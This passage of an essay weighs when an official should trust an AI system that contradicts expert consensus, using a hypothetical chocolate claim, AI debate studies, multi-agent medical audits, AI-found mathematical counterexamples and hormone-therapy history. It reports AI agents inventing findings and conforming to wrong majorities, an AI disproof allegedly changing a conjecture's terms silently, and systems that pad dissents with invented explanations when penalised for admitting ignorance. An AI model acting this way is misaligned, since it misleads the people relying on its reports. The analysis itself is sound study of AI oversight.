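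Debate could mislead her in new ways. Giving two debaters equal time makes the question look evenly balanced, although 97 percent of the specialists are on one side. The opponent may also lack relevant evidence, such as an unpublished feeding experiment that only dieticians have heard of, so her staff should give it the dieticians' written replies. She could also run the same kind of debate about a control consensus to see how often judges accept a false explanation.

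More judges may help if they decide separately. When Carro and colleagues put their human judges' answers into groups of three and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. Other groups discussed the question after the debate, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63 percent before the discussion to 62 percent after it. The official could therefore have three members of her staff read the debate and write down their verdicts before they talk to one another.

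### When AI examiners agree

It is easy to have several AI systems examine the explanation, but the strength of their combined approval as evidence depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI examiner approves 60 percent of true explanations and 30 percent of false ones, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 2. Approvals from three such examiners have a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 if the examiners err independently, but only 2, the same as a single approval, if they are copies that always agree.

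Discussion between the examiners can make this worse. Some medical AI systems imitate a hospital team by having language-model agents play different specialists, discuss a case and settle on an answer. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,400 cases handled by six such systems. In 98 percent of the cases, agents repeated their first opinions during the discussion instead of going back to the evidence. In 17 percent, an agent reported something that the case record or image did not support, and later reasoning often built on it. In one case, an agent chose the right answer at first but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp, and the agents then elaborated on the imaginary surgery.

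Giving agents job titles did not give them expertise, and in 43 percent of cases they failed to reason as their assigned specialty required. In 29 percent, the final answer gave weight to an agent's role when it should have relied on the evidence. This happened in 35 percent of the first attempts to combine the agents' opinions and in 69 percent of the third attempts. In 5 percent of cases, a wrong majority overrode a minority that was right. If a supplier offers the official a panel of "a dietician, a statistician and a historian", she should ask whether all three are the same model with different instructions.

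An AI auditor produced these figures, and it may have been too severe. Medical experts reviewed 400 of its judgments, half of which reported a failure. They rejected 48 of those 200 reports and found only six failures it had missed.

The AI panels in the debate experiment also tended to side with the majority. Carro and colleagues gave three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different starting beliefs and let them discuss a debate they had read. Judges who alone held the right answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, while judges who alone held the wrong answer corrected it 18 percent of the time. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49 to 44 percent. Panels of seven judges drawn from several different models improved through discussion, from 58 to 64 percent. But the researchers had also given those judges different personas, so the improvement may not have come from the mixture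 of models.

The official should use models from different developers, have each record its verdict before seeing the others, and keep the minority's reasons in the file. Even then, all the models will have learned about diet from much the same books and papers. She can measure how often they make the same mistakes by giving them explanations of errors that nobody made. If two examiners each approve 30 percent of these false explanations and err independently, both should approve about 9 percent of them. If both approve 25 percent, the second examiner's approval adds very little to the first.

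## Correct dissent with a wrong explanation or none

The examiners may reject the system's explanation of why dieticians think this chocolate is safe, or the system may offer none. The official then has to decide whether to drop the claim about schizophrenia too. Dissenters have been right in both situations. Tjio and Levan had the correct chromosome count in 1956 but only a few leads on why others had counted 48. Warren and Marshall were right about the ulcer bacterium, although the 1954 paper they blamed for the delay came too late to have caused the error.

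### Does a correction need an explanation?

A dissenter has to explain both the evidence on chocolate and why 97 percent of specialists read it differently. The knowledge hypothesis easily explains the specialists' agreement. Other things being equal, a dissent that leaves this agreement unexplained is worse supported than one that explains it. Einstein's theory of relativity, for example, implies that Newton's laws are almost exactly right for anything much slower than light, so it also explains why two centuries of measurements had seemed to confirm Newton. A physicist who said only that Newton was wrong would have made Newton's successful predictions look like a coincidence.

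If the official doesn't know what misled the dieticians, she can't rule out that it also misled the system or the people she asks to check it.

People often know that a claim is false without knowing why anyone believed it. Suppose a colleague tells the official that the storeroom key is in the top drawer, but she opens the drawer and finds it empty. She knows he is wrong, even if she doesn't know whether he misremembered, lied, or didn't notice someone taking the key. The causes of a belief can also be much harder to discover than whether it is true. Historians needed decades to work out most of what went wrong with the chromosome count. If people had to wait for that history before accepting a correction, its acceptance would depend on which letters and notebooks happened to survive.

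I think the two arguments apply to different situations. The official gives weight to the dieticians' agreement because they can assess the evidence and she cannot. If she could check the answer herself, as she could with the drawer, she would need neither their agreement nor a reason to discount it. When she can't check, their agreement keeps its weight until something undermines it, and an explanation of how they went wrong is one of the few things that might.

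### A counterexample that fits in a post

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that he had found a counterexample using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) traces a version of the conjecture to 1884 and its current form to 1939.

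The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from its rates of change. Where the determinant is not zero, the map is reversible nearby, because inputs close to each other give different outputs. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole thing. Alpöge's map turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into these three:

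- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can work back from that output to a single input. John D. Cook's *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) calls the determinant a tedious but simple calculus exercise. The official could check the two inputs with a calculator and the determinant with standard algebra software, without needing to ask why anyone had believed the conjecture.

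The counterexample was accepted within hours. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs. They date their work July 20 and report that other computer checks appeared on the day of the announcement. On July 21, Terence Tao worked through a geometric account on his blog, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), but wrote that he still had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, dates a geometric explanation of the counterexample to July 23.

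These accounts explain why the map works but not why mathematicians missed it. Tao does offer a clue about that. For a map of this size, more than a thousand coefficients of the determinant have to vanish at once, and the map has far fewer coefficients to adjust, so a blind search looked hopeless.

van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, provides another clue. He had worked on the problem since 1985, and in September he rebuilt the counterexample by making the simplest choice at each step. His starting point was the polynomial *x* + *x*²*y*, which a 1955 theorem rules out as part of any two-dimensional counterexample. At first he assumed that using it in three dimensions was "too much to hope for", but it turned out to work. So an expert who already knew that the conjecture was false still underestimated how simple a counterexample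 could be. Other specialists may have made the same misjudgment for decades, but one man's reaction after the announcement is thin evidence of that.

It is also unclear how many specialists believed the conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed as a question in 1939. An evaluator who had insisted on an explanation of why the consensus was wrong might have been asking about a consensus that did not exist.

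### What a proof checker settles

Most proofs are too long for an outsider to follow, but a proof checker can verify that every step follows from stated assumptions by fixed rules. In Lean, a widely used checker, the word "sorry" marks an unproved step. OpenAI published ten results from its Astra model in August 2026, with a 249-page manuscript, and Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no "sorry". An evaluator who runs such files and confirms that nobody has added extra assumptions does not have to trust the model or understand the argument.

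She still has to know that the files prove the right statement. Sra (2026), in *GPT, the Counterexample Machine*, sets three conditions for admitting a refutation to a public collection. The conjecture must have been published before the search began, the refutation must keep the conjecture's original terms exactly, and others must be able to verify the refutation independently. A proof checker helps only with the last condition. Sra mentions an allegation that an AI system's disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture is invalid because the system silently used a kind of group that the conjecture excludes. Every step of such a proof could still be valid. To guard against this, the evaluator can have a specialist read the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

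OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 was much larger and more uneven. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that it contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation that posed about 4,000 problems to an internal model. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of those without them could contain errors.

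OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covered ten results in August. After its much larger release that followed, the company withdrew three papers within 24 hours because of a single sign error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites Retraction Watch. The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also reworked 14 more papers, and a representative said that it had published about half the results without full verification.

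A result without a formal proof has to be checked by reading the paper, which isn't always possible. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up one of his favorite problems and found the solution unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. An evaluator should not treat such a paper as checked just because Lean has verified others alongside it.

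The release also provides little evidence about dissent. Several of its best-known claims, including one that narrows down where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero, support what specialists already expected, so if the proofs are right, there is no human error to explain.

In the chocolate case, a checker could confirm that the system's conclusion follows from its statistical assumptions, but not that the hospital records are accurate or that the patients resemble the public. The official can therefore waive the requirement to explain why the consensus was wrong much more readily for a theorem than for a claim about food.

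### Why mathematicians missed the unit-distance construction

The clearest case of an AI system overturning a belief that most specialists held came two months before Alpöge's post. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that if the maximum number of pairs is written as a power of *n*, the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows. OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that an internal model had disproved the conjecture.

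*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents a shorter proof and reflections by nine mathematicians. Noga Alon writes there that probably every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, and that the common belief was that Erdős was right. OpenAI had asked Daniel Litt to check the model's proof, and he convinced himself fairly quickly that it was correct. The explanations of why people had missed it came later, and none of the nine treats them as a reason to believe the result.

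The explanations are also different from one another:

- Thomas Bloom thinks four things had to coincide. A good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, believe that Erdős's construction could be extended to other number systems, and know enough of an advanced branch of number theory to finish the job.
- Timothy Gowers says it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. The conjecture implies another one, about how many different distances a set of points must have, and others had already proved almost all of that. He took this as a sign that the unit-distance conjecture was true as well.
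- Will Sawin points to a mathematical trap. The grid belongs to one number system, and the natural next step is to choose a different system and take more and more points from it. But that gives the same growth whichever system a mathematician picks, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. The model instead used a sequence of ever more complicated systems.
- Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. Nobody had a reason to assemble them.

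Sawin's account is the most specific, and some evidence supports it. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample. He considered families of number systems whose complexity stayed bounded, thought of letting it increase, and was put off because that approach is hard to control and often fails. His attempt also shows that trying to disprove the conjecture was not enough.

The model's written reasoning also gives evidence about why it avoided the error. Arul Shankar read the reasoning and reports that a significant majority of it went into looking for a counterexample. This is better evidence than an explanation the model might give if asked afterward, although written reasoning can be incomplete.

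Suppose an evaluator had required the model to explain the mathematicians' error before anyone could check the proof. The model could have answered that mathematicians trusted Erdős and therefore looked for proofs instead of counterexamples. That would have been roughly right, but the same is roughly true of many famous conjectures that are correct, so it would have been weak evidence that this one was false. Sawin's trap is a much better explanation, but he described it after reading the proof. Here the first-order case helped people find the explanation, so waiting for the explanation before checking the proof would have been the wrong order.

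A simple experiment would not have helped either. In the version Alon and colleagues work out, the exponent of *n* exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is far too little to notice in any set of points a computer could plot.

The explanation is still useful after experts accept the dissent, because it suggests where else they may have gone wrong. Sawin tried to extend the method to two related problems and found serious obstacles in both. Litt suggests more broadly that specialists may have fixed on a wrong belief or lacked ideas from a neighboring field. If so, he thinks mathematics has missed some good work because of specialization.

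### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Medical evidence is rarely as conclusive as a counterexample. In the 1990s many doctors believed that hormone therapy after menopause protected women's hearts. Large observational studies, in which researchers follow people who choose their own treatment, had found roughly a third to a half less heart disease among women who took hormones. Then the Women's Health Initiative, an American trial, randomly assigned 16,608 women to estrogen plus progestin or to a placebo. Researchers stopped the treatment early, in 2002. In the final analysis, heart disease was about 24 percent more common in the hormone group.

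The usual explanation was that healthier women had chosen the treatment. Women who took hormones tended to be richer, better educated and more attentive to their health, so they would have had fewer heart attacks anyway. This explanation is sensible, and such self-selection is a well-known weakness of observational studies.

In 2008 the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán and colleagues tested how much of the conflict had another cause. They reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the observational studies that had suggested a benefit, as if it were a series of trials. In each one, they compared nurses who were just starting hormones with similar nurses who were not. Earlier analyses had compared current users with women who had never used hormones. Many current users had already taken the pills for years without a heart attack, so those comparisons could miss early harm.

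In the new analysis, nurses who started hormones had 42 percent more heart disease over the first two years than those who did not, and about the same amount over the whole follow-up. The apparent benefit had largely disappeared, even though the researchers used the same study and could not adjust for unmeasured differences between the women. If those differences had been the main cause of the benefit, some of the benefit should have remained. Hernán and colleagues concluded that most of the conflict with the trial came from the length of follow-up and from how long after menopause the women started hormones.

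Their result does not rule out the older explanation. The 95 percent confidence interval for the first two years ran from 8 percent less heart disease to 120 percent more, and the researchers knew the trial's results when they designed their analysis. Women who stay on hormones for years may also be healthier than those who quit, which is a version of the older explanation. In other observational studies, wealth and education may have mattered more than they did among nurses.

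The effect of treatment timing is still in dispute. In the 2008 analysis, heart disease was 16 percent less common among nurses who started within ten years of menopause and 12 percent more common among those who started later, but either difference could have been due to chance. Women in the trial were 63 on average, older than most women who seek treatment for hot flashes. Trials in younger women have been small or have measured artery thickness instead of heart attacks. In 2022 the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommended against taking hormones to prevent chronic disease. In November 2025 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would remove the prominent warning about heart disease from hormone products, partly because the trial's participants were older.

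Doctors were right in 2002 to stop prescribing these hormones to protect older women's hearts, even though the leading explanation of their mistake was at best incomplete. The better explanation mattered because it changed which women the correction applied to, much as the gluon result left the textbook argument intact for ordinary momenta. If the AI system is right about chocolate but wrong about why dieticians missed the harm, the official may act on a true claim and still apply it to the wrong products or people.

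### A good record and no reasons

Some systems can't produce any explanation, even a wrong one. Suppose the official's system outputs only probabilities, but has often been right when dieticians were wrong. That record can serve part of the purpose of an error explanation. It gives her a reason to side with the system without relying on its reasoning about chocolate, so it meets the independence condition.

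The official has to judge the system by the cases where it disagreed with the dieticians, though, because its overall accuracy can be high even if its dissents are usually wrong. Suppose the system and the dieticians answered 1,000 past questions. They agreed on 950 and were right each time. They disagreed on the other 50, and later evidence favored the system 10 times and the dieticians 40 times. The system was right on 960 questions, or 96 percent, but on only 20 percent of those where it dissented.

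The record must also include the failures. Wood points out that the unit-distance result does not show how often AI systems have wrongly claimed a proof. The October release has a similar limitation, since OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing the published results by the 4,000 problems therefore does not measure how reliable the model's claims are. An evaluator should have someone other than the supplier log the system's predictions before the answers are known.

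Finally, the past cases have to resemble the new one. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model did well on patients doctors had tested, but it overrated the risk of some untested patients because it lacked their electrocardiograms. Likewise, correctly predicting the results of thirty short feeding trials does not show that a system can detect a rare psychiatric illness that takes years to develop.

Even with a relevant record, the official knows how often the system is right but not why, or which of its dissents are wrong. She also may not notice when a change in recipes or hospital coding makes the old record useless.

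### When to waive, relax or keep the requirement

The official should waive the requirement when people who don't trust the system can verify the first-order case directly and have confirmed that it addresses the original question. A calculation, an explicit counterexample and a formal proof of the right statement all qualify. If she rejected such a claim for lack of an explanation when it was true, mathematicians might spend more years trying to prove something false, or build further results on it. Rejecting it would give her no extra protection, because the check already provides the protection that the explanation was meant to provide.

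She should relax the requirement when the evidence is strong and independent but leaves room for doubt, as with a large randomized trial or a good record of similar dissents. The system should still say what it thinks misled the experts and how sure it is, and "I don't know" should be an acceptable answer. If she penalizes that answer more than a weak explanation, the system will give her weak explanations instead. She should also limit her decision to the people and products the evidence covers, because nobody yet knows how far the correction extends.

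Rejecting a true claim can cause serious harm. The hormone trial found about seven extra cases of heart disease for every 10,000 women treated for a year. If doctors had waited from 2002 until 2008 for a better explanation, and that rate had held, every million women on the treatment would have had about 4,200 extra cases.

The requirement should apply in full when the official can't verify the first-order case, no independent group has tested it, and the system has no relevant record, as with the chocolate claim. Her main evidence is then the system's word against that of 97 percent of the specialists, and without a sound explanation she should keep relying on the specialists. If the system is right, people will keep eating something that harms them, perhaps severely. She can reduce that risk without accepting the claim by paying for an independent study and buying another snack in the meantime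 if it costs about the same.

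## How far the explanation should change confidence

The requirement applies in full to the chocolate claim. Suppose the AI system has given its explanation and the official's staff have checked it. How much the result should change her confidence depends partly on how strong the dieticians' agreement was as evidence in the first place. An explanation that would be enough to reject a weak consensus may barely reduce her confidence in a strong one.

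### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Tucker (2003), in *The epistemic significance of consensus*, treats agreement among experts as an event that needs explaining. The knowledge hypothesis is one candidate, and it competes with others such as fear, a common interest or a shared bias. If the rivals are false or explain the agreement less well, the agreement is a plausible but fallible sign of knowledge. Tucker argues that the knowledge hypothesis does best when a consensus has three features:

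- It is uncoerced. Miller gives Tucker's counterexample, the Soviet consensus on Trofim Lysenko's biology, which scientists could reject only at the risk of a labor camp.
- It is "uniquely heterogeneous", meaning that the members share no interest, ideology or bias that could explain their agreement instead. Tucker compares this to a controlled experiment, in which the subjects have nothing in common except the thing under test.
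- It is large, because a small mixed group might agree by accident.

Under these conditions, Tucker says, the experts' agreement is more probable if they know than if they don't. The official can illustrate the difference with invented numbers. Suppose dieticians would reach 97 percent agreement that a food is safe in 38 percent of the cases where it is safe, since they never form a firm view about many safe foods, and in 3 percent of the cases where it causes a serious illness. Their agreement is then about 12.7 times as probable if the chocolate is safe as it is if the chocolate causes a serious illness. An error explanation is a reason to raise the 3 percent figure. If a bad questionnaire would have hidden the harm from nearly everyone, dieticians would have agreed about as often whether the food was safe or harmful, and the ratio drops toward one.

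Tucker's conditions therefore show how much the system has to explain. If every dietician took candy makers' money, that one cause could explain the whole profession's error. If only a fifth did, the system would still have to explain why the other four-fifths were wrong. It might then offer a different cause for each group, such as money, the questionnaire or habit. Tucker thinks separate causes rarely happen to produce the same error. If three unrelated causes each had a 30 percent chance of pushing their group toward the same wrong answer, all three would do so only 2.7 percent of the time.

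Miller and the philosopher Miriam Solomon think they are more common than that. Miller's example is the long consensus that acid causes stomach ulcers. He thinks it survived because of Palmer's standing, a belief that no bacteria could live in such an acidic place, and drug companies' lack of interest in a one-time cure while they held patents on antacids. (Palmer's paper came too late to have started the consensus, but it could have sustained it.) Miller also questions the arithmetic. If each of 100 people has a 95 percent chance of believing something, all 100 will believe it less than 1 percent of the time, but at least 90 will believe it about 99 percent of the time. The chance of complete agreement therefore understates how easily a consensus with a few dissenters can form. Tucker published a rebuttal in 2014.

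The official doesn't need to settle this dispute. She can accept an explanation with several causes, but each cause needs its own records, and the system should say why they all pushed in the same direction.

### Miller's three conditions

Miller doesn't think a varied membership is enough, because people from very different backgrounds may all have used the same flawed method. He proposes three conditions, each of which a consensus can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

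The first, "social calibration", requires experts to share standards of evidence, technical language and a basic picture of what they are studying, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Miller cites the document from the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. According to one study, the delegates could agree because they left terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation. If some dieticians who call chocolate safe mean that it doesn't poison anyone, and others mean that it has no psychiatric effects, the 97 percent consensus against the system's claim is weaker than it looks. The system could then explain the consensus by pointing to the survey's wording.

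The second condition, "apparent consilience of evidence", is met when several kinds of evidence seem to agree in supporting the experts' view, and the experts are not ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. Suppose population studies, feeding experiments and laboratory work on brain tissue all seem to show that the chocolate is harmless. A flaw in a diet questionnaire would explain only the result of the population studies. The system would also have to explain the other two results, or show that dieticians give them little weight.

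The third is social diversity, which Miller supports with his imaginary tobacco case. A diverse group also offers some protection against influences nobody has thought of, much as randomization in a drug trial evens out differences nobody measured. If dieticians with public funding, private funding and no funding all reject the claim, an explanation based on money is doubtful even before anyone examines their finances.

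Philosophers disagree about whether diversity is necessary. Miller reports that Jacob Stegenga thinks rigorous methods for assessing evidence can serve the same purpose, and that too much diversity can interfere with them. The official can't judge the rigor of nutrition research, so Miller's version is more useful to her.

### What a few dissenters add

The 3 percent of specialists who don't reject the system's claim may give the official more reason to doubt it. Finnur Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a little dissent often makes a consensus stronger evidence for a layperson. His main example is climate science, where about 97 percent of the papers that took a position endorsed human-caused warming.

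The argument depends on a rival explanation called "Groupthink": once a majority had formed, nearly all the other experts adopted its opinion without looking at the evidence. If that happened, a layperson learns nothing from how far the majority exceeds half. Groupthink tends to produce complete agreement, whereas a few people usually dissent when fallible people think for themselves. Groupthink is therefore a more likely explanation when the experts all agree than when a few dissent.

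In Dellsén's example, a layperson already knows that 51 of 100 experts accept a theory and thinks there is a 1 percent chance of groupthink. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 has a 90 percent chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10 percent chance if it is false. If it is true, about 44 of them should accept it, for a total of 95, and there is only about a 0.6 percent chance that all 49 will. Agreement by all 100 therefore makes groupthink much more likely. The theory gets the most support when 95 experts accept it, and agreement by all 100 supports it only about as much as agreement by 86.

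The result depends on the numbers, and Dellsén doesn't claim that dissent always helps. He excludes questions on which experts are very unlikely to be wrong, such as whether the earth is round. He also concedes that his argument is much weaker when a layperson has strong reason to think the experts missed an important piece of evidence. The system may be claiming exactly this about chocolate, so the 3 percent figure should reassure the official only until a hidden trial is found.

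Until then, Dellsén's argument weakens two points the system might make. The system could quote the few dieticians who agree with it, but a large and independent-minded profession would contain a few such people even if the chocolate were harmless. It could also claim that dieticians just follow their leaders, but then it would have to explain why 3 percent did not.

Dellsén makes a related point about neighboring questions in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*. Suppose dieticians argue bitterly about salt and eggs but agree about chocolate. If the system says they agree because they follow the crowd, it has to explain why they didn't also come to agree about salt and eggs. It can add a special reason why conformity worked only for chocolate, but that makes its explanation more complicated and gives the official another claim to check. A questionnaire that listed salt and eggs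 properly but lumped all chocolate together would explain the pattern without any such addition. Dellsén concludes that the experts' shared view is more likely to be justified by their evidence, but leaves open how much this bears on whether the view is true.

### A hundred experts, about three opinions

Tucker, Miller and Dellsén all worry about experts who go wrong together. A formula that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes from a 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish shows how much this matters. If *n* experts make errors and *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two of them, the effective number of independent opinions is

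*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 100 experts and *r* = 0.3, this is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Suppose each expert estimates some quantity, and the errors of each have variance *v*, a measure of how widely they scatter. The average of all *n* estimates has variance *rv* + (1 − *r*)*v*/*n*. The second term shrinks as more experts join, because their individual errors cancel out, but the first stays the same. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the first term as a constant penalty for correlation. The average of *m* independent experts would have variance *v*/*m*, and setting the two variances equal gives the formula for *m*.

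The effective number of experts therefore stays below 1/*r*, however many she consults. With *r* = 0.3, a thousand dieticians are still equivalent to only about 3.3 independent ones. Lowering the correlation helps much more than adding people, since 100 experts with *r* = 0.05 are equivalent to about 17. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) reaches the same general conclusion, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

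Nobody has measured *r* for dieticians, but researchers have measured it for AI systems. Kohli had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99 percent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and errors were more strongly correlated between models of the same family (0.53) than between models of different families (0.34). Errors may also be more strongly correlated between dieticians who trained in the same department.

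People did better than the models in Kohli's study, with effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8. The comparison is biased in their favor, because Kohli counted the majority opinion of 100 human annotators as the right answer, so any mistake that most annotators made was counted as correct.

Correlation between advisers can make a shared error likely enough that an official should plan for it. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated 14 advisers who were each right 70 percent of the time. If they were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. All 14 were wrong about 1.5 percent of the time when the hidden factors behind their answers had a correlation of 0.5.

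The official can't estimate *r* from her survey, because *r* measures how correlated the experts' errors are, and the dieticians may agree because they are all right. She would need their past answers to questions that later evidence settled. The formula also assumes that errors are equally correlated for every pair of experts, and it measures the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide for yes-or-no opinions.

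An error explanation is partly a claim that *r* is high. If the system shows that every dietician relied on the same three data sets, the official should treat their agreement as a few opinions instead of hundreds. That alone doesn't make those opinions unreliable. A hundred people who read the same thermometer make perfectly correlated errors, so their reports count as only one reading, but that reading is still accurate if the thermometer is good. For the official to give the dieticians' opinion no weight, the system also has to establish the unreliability premise, that the data sets would have made chocolate look safe whether or not it was.

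### Working out the odds

The official can now combine her starting opinion with what her staff found. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that, given the system's argument and the dieticians' rejection of it, she thinks the dissent has a 5 percent chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 19. To update, she multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of what she has learned.

In a hypothetical set of 2,000 dissents like this one, 100 are right and 1,900 are wrong. The system offers an explanation for 90 percent of the right dissents and 80 percent of the wrong ones. The explanation survives the checks in 50 percent of all the right dissents and 5 percent of all the wrong ones.

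| What the official learns | Right dissents | Wrong dissents | Likelihood ratio | Chance the dissent is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system offered an explanation | 90 | 1,520 | 1.125 | 5.6% |
| It offered none | 10 | 380 | 0.5 | 2.6% |
| It offered one that passed the checks | 50 | 95 | 10 | 34% |
| It offered none that passed | 50 | 1,805 | 0.53 | 2.7% |

An explanation that nobody has checked raises her confidence that the system is right from 5 to 5.6 percent, which hardly justifies the time spent reading it. A missing explanation lowers her confidence to 2.6 percent. That change is bigger because, in this example, explanations are missing less often than they are given, but she was already fairly sure that the system was wrong.

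Passing the checks makes a dissent much more likely to be right, but the chance is still only 34 percent. Wrong dissents are so much more common at the start that the 5 percent of them that pass outnumber the half of right ones that pass. An official who sees her staff confirm the system's explanation about the questionnaire may find 34 percent disappointingly low, because people often forget how unlikely something was before the evidence arrived.

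The starting figure matters as much as the ratio. If she had started at 1 percent, the same successful checks would have raised her confidence to 9 percent, and if she had started at 20 percent, to 71 percent. The ratio is uncertain too. A test on control consensuses can estimate it, but the invented forty-case test gave an interval from about 1.3 to 12, which would put her confidence between 6 and 39 percent.

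### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying ratios is valid only when each new piece of evidence adds something to the earlier ones. The system offered every explanation that passed, so the ratio of 10 for passing already includes the ratio of 1.125 for offering an explanation. Multiplying by both counts the offer twice, though the mistake is small in this case, giving 37 percent instead of 34.

Counting related findings as separate evidence can raise confidence far too much. Suppose the official's staff confirm that the questionnaire has one entry for chocolate, that most large studies used it, and that most reviews cite those studies. They judge each finding to be three times as probable if the dissent is right as if it is wrong. Multiplying the three ratios gives 27, which would raise confidence in the dissent from 5 percent to 59 percent. But once the questionnaire became standard, the studies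 were bound to use it and the reviews were bound to cite the studies. If the second and third findings follow from the first, the combined ratio is still 3, and confidence should rise only to 14 percent.

For each new finding, she should ask how surprising it would be to someone who already knew the earlier ones. A survey in which dieticians name feeding experiments as their main reason would be surprising even after the evidence about questionnaires, so she should give it its own ratio. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyzes the same problem for experts whose opinions depend on shared data.

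Her starting figure can also overlap with later evidence. The 5 percent already reflects the system's argument about chocolate and the dieticians' rejection of it, which is another reason to insist on the independence condition. She also shouldn't lower her confidence in the dissent again each time another dietician writes in to say it is wrong.

### From debunked to false

Because debunking a belief doesn't show that it is false, as Kahane insisted, even a perfect error explanation can raise the official's confidence only so far. Suppose the official had read the system's analysis before she knew what dieticians thought and had given it a 40 percent chance of being right. Their agreement, which was 12.7 times as probable if the chocolate was safe, then brought her down to 5 percent. A perfect debunking cancels that factor of 12.7 and takes her back to 40 percent. It can't take her any higher,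 because all it does is remove the dieticians from the calculation. (The 34 percent in the table is below this limit because an explanation can pass the checks and still be wrong.)

The official should therefore write down two figures at the start, one that ignores the experts' opinion and one that includes it. If the system had given no evidence about chocolate, the first figure might be 1 percent, since few foods cause any particular disease. A history of dietetics, however damaging to the experts, would then leave her at 1 percent.

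Some explanations discredit the experts and also provide direct evidence on the question itself. If candy makers hid a trial, its discovery helps explain why dieticians were wrong, and its results are direct evidence about chocolate. An explanation like that can raise her confidence above 40 percent. She should count the results once, as direct evidence, and judge separately how much their absence misled people.

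She usually needs a new test of the claim itself to get from 34 percent to a figure she could act on. Suppose she pays for a population study that records candy bars separately. The study would find harm 80 percent of the time if the chocolate is harmful and 5 percent of the time if it is not, so a positive result is 16 times as likely in the first case. If the explanation has passed its checks, a positive result raises her confidence from 34 to 89 percent. Without an explanation, the same result would raise it from 2.6 to about 30 percent. A negative result after a successful explanation would lower it from 34 to 10 percent, even though everything the system said about the old questionnaire might be true.

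### Three policies

An agency that receives many dissents needs a rule for handling them. It could require an explanation and ignore any dissent without one. It could properly investigate every dissent that comes with an explanation, and might still investigate others for different reasons. Or it could treat the explanation as graded evidence, which changes the odds that the dissent is right by its likelihood ratio but never decides the matter alone.

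The necessary condition is the easiest to administer, but in the illustration it helps little. It rejects 380 wrong dissents and 10 right ones, leaving the agency with 1,610 cases, of which 1,520 are wrong. It also encourages systems to invent explanations. Developers who learn that unexplained dissents are rejected will make sure their systems always give an explanation, and once every dissent has one, its presence carries no information. If the agency also requires the explanation to pass the checks, only 145 cases are left and about a third of them are right, but it has then rejected half of all the right dissents, possibly including a counterexample that anyone could have confirmed with a calculator.

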